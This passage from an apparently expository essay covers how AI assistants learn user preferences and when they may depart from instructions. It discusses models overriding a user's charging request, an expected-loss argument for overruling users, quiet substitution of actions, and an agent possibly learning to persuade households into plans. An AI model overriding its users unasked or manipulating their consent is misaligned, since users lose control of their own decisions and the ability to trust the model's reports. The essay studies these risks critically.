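The interview helped, but less than a reader of its transcripts might expect, since more than a quarter of people preferred their original feed. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the original. Effort alone is unlikely to explain the preference for the interview feed. Participants may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on and favoured it, but people who wrote a second description had also done extra work and showed no clear preference for the resulting feed.

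Some feeds built from interviews were too narrow. The interviewer didn't know which posts were available, so it could help someone describe an ideal feed that few posts matched. One person who asked for Star Wars content got less of it from the interview feed than from the feed based on their original description. People also answered questions they didn't care much about, and the system could then give those answers too much weight. Participants could rate each preference as mild, ordinary or essential, but this didn't fully solve the problem.

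Popowski and colleagues conclude that suggestions help form preferences as well as reveal them. Participants often adopted, edited or rejected what the interviewer proposed, and some copied its wording directly. This fits the evidence from Slovic's casino and *ACCORD*'s running shoes. But the experiment did not measure how much the suggestions changed what people wanted. To find out, researchers could randomly vary the suggestions and check whether people with similar first descriptions ended up wanting different feeds.

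The interview may also have made people harder to please. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed built from their first description, perhaps because they had thought more carefully about what they wanted. But they rated both feeds in the same session, so the first may have looked worse beside a better one.

If suggestions influence what people want, the assistant should make its early suggestions easy to reject and let people change their minds after seeing the result. Participants in this study could correct the written description but not the finished feed. Someone who saw 20 posts and complained that they were repetitive would have given the system information that no interview had produced.

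An assistant can also find out what its user wants by previewing an action before taking it. In *EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent first asks a household four questions about its preferences. When the electricity grid is short of power, the agent draws up a plan for the heating or cooling, the car charger and other appliances, and describes the likely effects. The household can accept the plan, ask for changes or reject it. If they reject it, the home runs as usual.

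Wu and colleagues tested the agent in simulated homes and asked 584 people to judge its plans while playing an assigned household member. Participants accepted 72% of the agent's plans, compared with 45% of another AI agent's and 26% of a conventional controller's. They didn't experience the results of the plans, such as a warm room, so the acceptance rates are better evidence of which plans looked acceptable than of which ones people would tolerate at home.

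Previews should work best for results that people can judge by looking, such as an itinerary or a web page. The developer who asked for numbered pages and got endless scrolling would have spotted the problem in a sketch. Showing "62°F tonight" is less helpful to a user who can't imagine how that will feel. A trial night with an easy way to cancel would be a better preview for that person.

### When an assistant may depart from an instruction

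Questions and previews don't settle what an assistant should do if it still believes the user has asked for the wrong thing. Choosing a seat for a traveller who hasn't mentioned one only fills a gap in the request, but buying the $1,150 ticket for someone who asked for the cheapest flight overrules what they asked for.

Jonah and colleagues tested models on a request that conflicted with the user's calendar. A householder asks for the car to charge overnight, but the calendar shows a departure at 5:30, before the charging would finish. The benchmark marks a model correct if it meets the departure time and incorrect if it follows the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the departure time in every run, and GPT-4o-mini followed the request in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash met the departure time in one run out of three, and in all three when its instructions included a rule that firm constraints take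 priority over cost.

These results come from very few runs, so they are a poor guide to how the models would behave in general. But they show that the same request can produce opposite actions, depending on which model a household uses.

The benchmark's verdict is sensible if the calendar is right, but the householder may have postponed the trip without updating it. The models couldn't check, because they could only enter a schedule or report that none was possible. A real assistant could tell the householder that the car won't be ready by 5:30 and ask whether that matters. The householder has just typed a request, so they are probably still there to answer.

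The choice is harder when nobody answers. Suppose that following the request when the trip is real does 100 points of harm, and changing the schedule when the trip is off wastes 10 points of electricity. If *p* is the probability that the trip is real, the average loss is 100*p* points from following the request and 10(1 − *p*) points from changing the schedule, so changing it is better whenever *p* is above about 9%.

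This is a strong argument against literal obedience, since even a small chance of serious harm can outweigh a minor inconvenience. But an overconfident assistant could use it to justify almost anything, because the assistant estimates both the probability and the harm, and it may be wrong about either. A thermostat that overrode every hold would have been wrong to do so in more than two-thirds of the households in the earlier example.

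The calculation also leaves out the user's wish to decide. Many people would rather make their own choice about their car, even if they sometimes choose badly. If being overruled subtracts another 30 points for the householder, the assistant should change the schedule only when *p* is above about 36%. Nobody knows the right number for a given person, but the user can provide a rough one by telling the assistant in advance how much freedom it has. For example, if the user allows it to spend up to $50 more for a better flight, doing so follows the instruction instead of departing from it.

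Predictability is another reason to follow instructions. People learn to use a machine by seeing how it responds to their input, which is difficult if it keeps reinterpreting that input. Some Nest owners limited their adjustments because they worried about what the thermostat would learn from them. If an assistant often second-guessed its users, they might exaggerate their instructions to get their way, which would make the instructions even less reliable as evidence of what they want.

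Following a request literally doesn't fully avoid these problems. "The cheapest flight" has no single literal meaning until somebody decides whether to include baggage fees or the price of a night in an airport hotel, and whether to consider flights from a different city. An assistant that ignores all three has also made a choice for the traveller, who may be just as surprised by it.

Bernheim's distinction between ends and means helps in some cases. If someone asks for 80°F so that the house will reach 70°F sooner, the assistant can reasonably question the method because the person has stated the goal. If someone wants to sleep at 72°F, there is no comparable mistake to correct, however much gas the heating uses. Even when the method seems mistaken, the assistant should explain why before changing the setting, because the house might have two-stage heating, in which case the owner could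 be right about 80°F.

The user needs to be able to find out what the assistant did. They can usually trace a bad result to what they typed if the assistant followed their instruction, but if it quietly substituted another action, they may not know there was a decision to question, and may blame themselves or the wrong part of the system. A visible note of the original instruction, the change and the reason would make it possible to hold the assistant's developer responsible for a bad substitution. Current models can easily report conflicts, since the coding agents that followed outdated instruction files almost always reported them when asked.

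As a further safeguard, Jonah and colleagues recommend that a separate, conventional program check every schedule against deadlines and power limits before any appliance starts. This check can stop an impossible plan without guessing what the user would prefer instead. It interferes less if it lets the user resolve the problem than if it repairs the plan without telling them. But it can't detect a feasible schedule that isn't what the household wanted.

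An assistant also risks persuading the user to accept a plan instead of improving it. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, households accepted 77% of the agent's plans when it explained them in terms of the household's own concerns, but 37% when it gave a generic explanation of the same plans, with the same comfort and cost.

The personal explanation may have told people something they needed to know that the generic one left out, or the agent may have learned which arguments would persuade each household. The simulation can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measured acceptance and its households were language models. The difference matters when the request comes from a company that benefits from agreement, as the grid operator does here. An agent rewarded for consent could get better at obtaining it without learning more about what people want.

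Researchers could test whether an agent's personal explanations persuade people to approve plans they don't want. They could give real households the same plan with either a personal explanation or a plain one containing the same facts, and ask after an evening with the plan whether the household would accept it again. The personal explanation would have this effect if it produced more acceptances at first and more regret afterwards.
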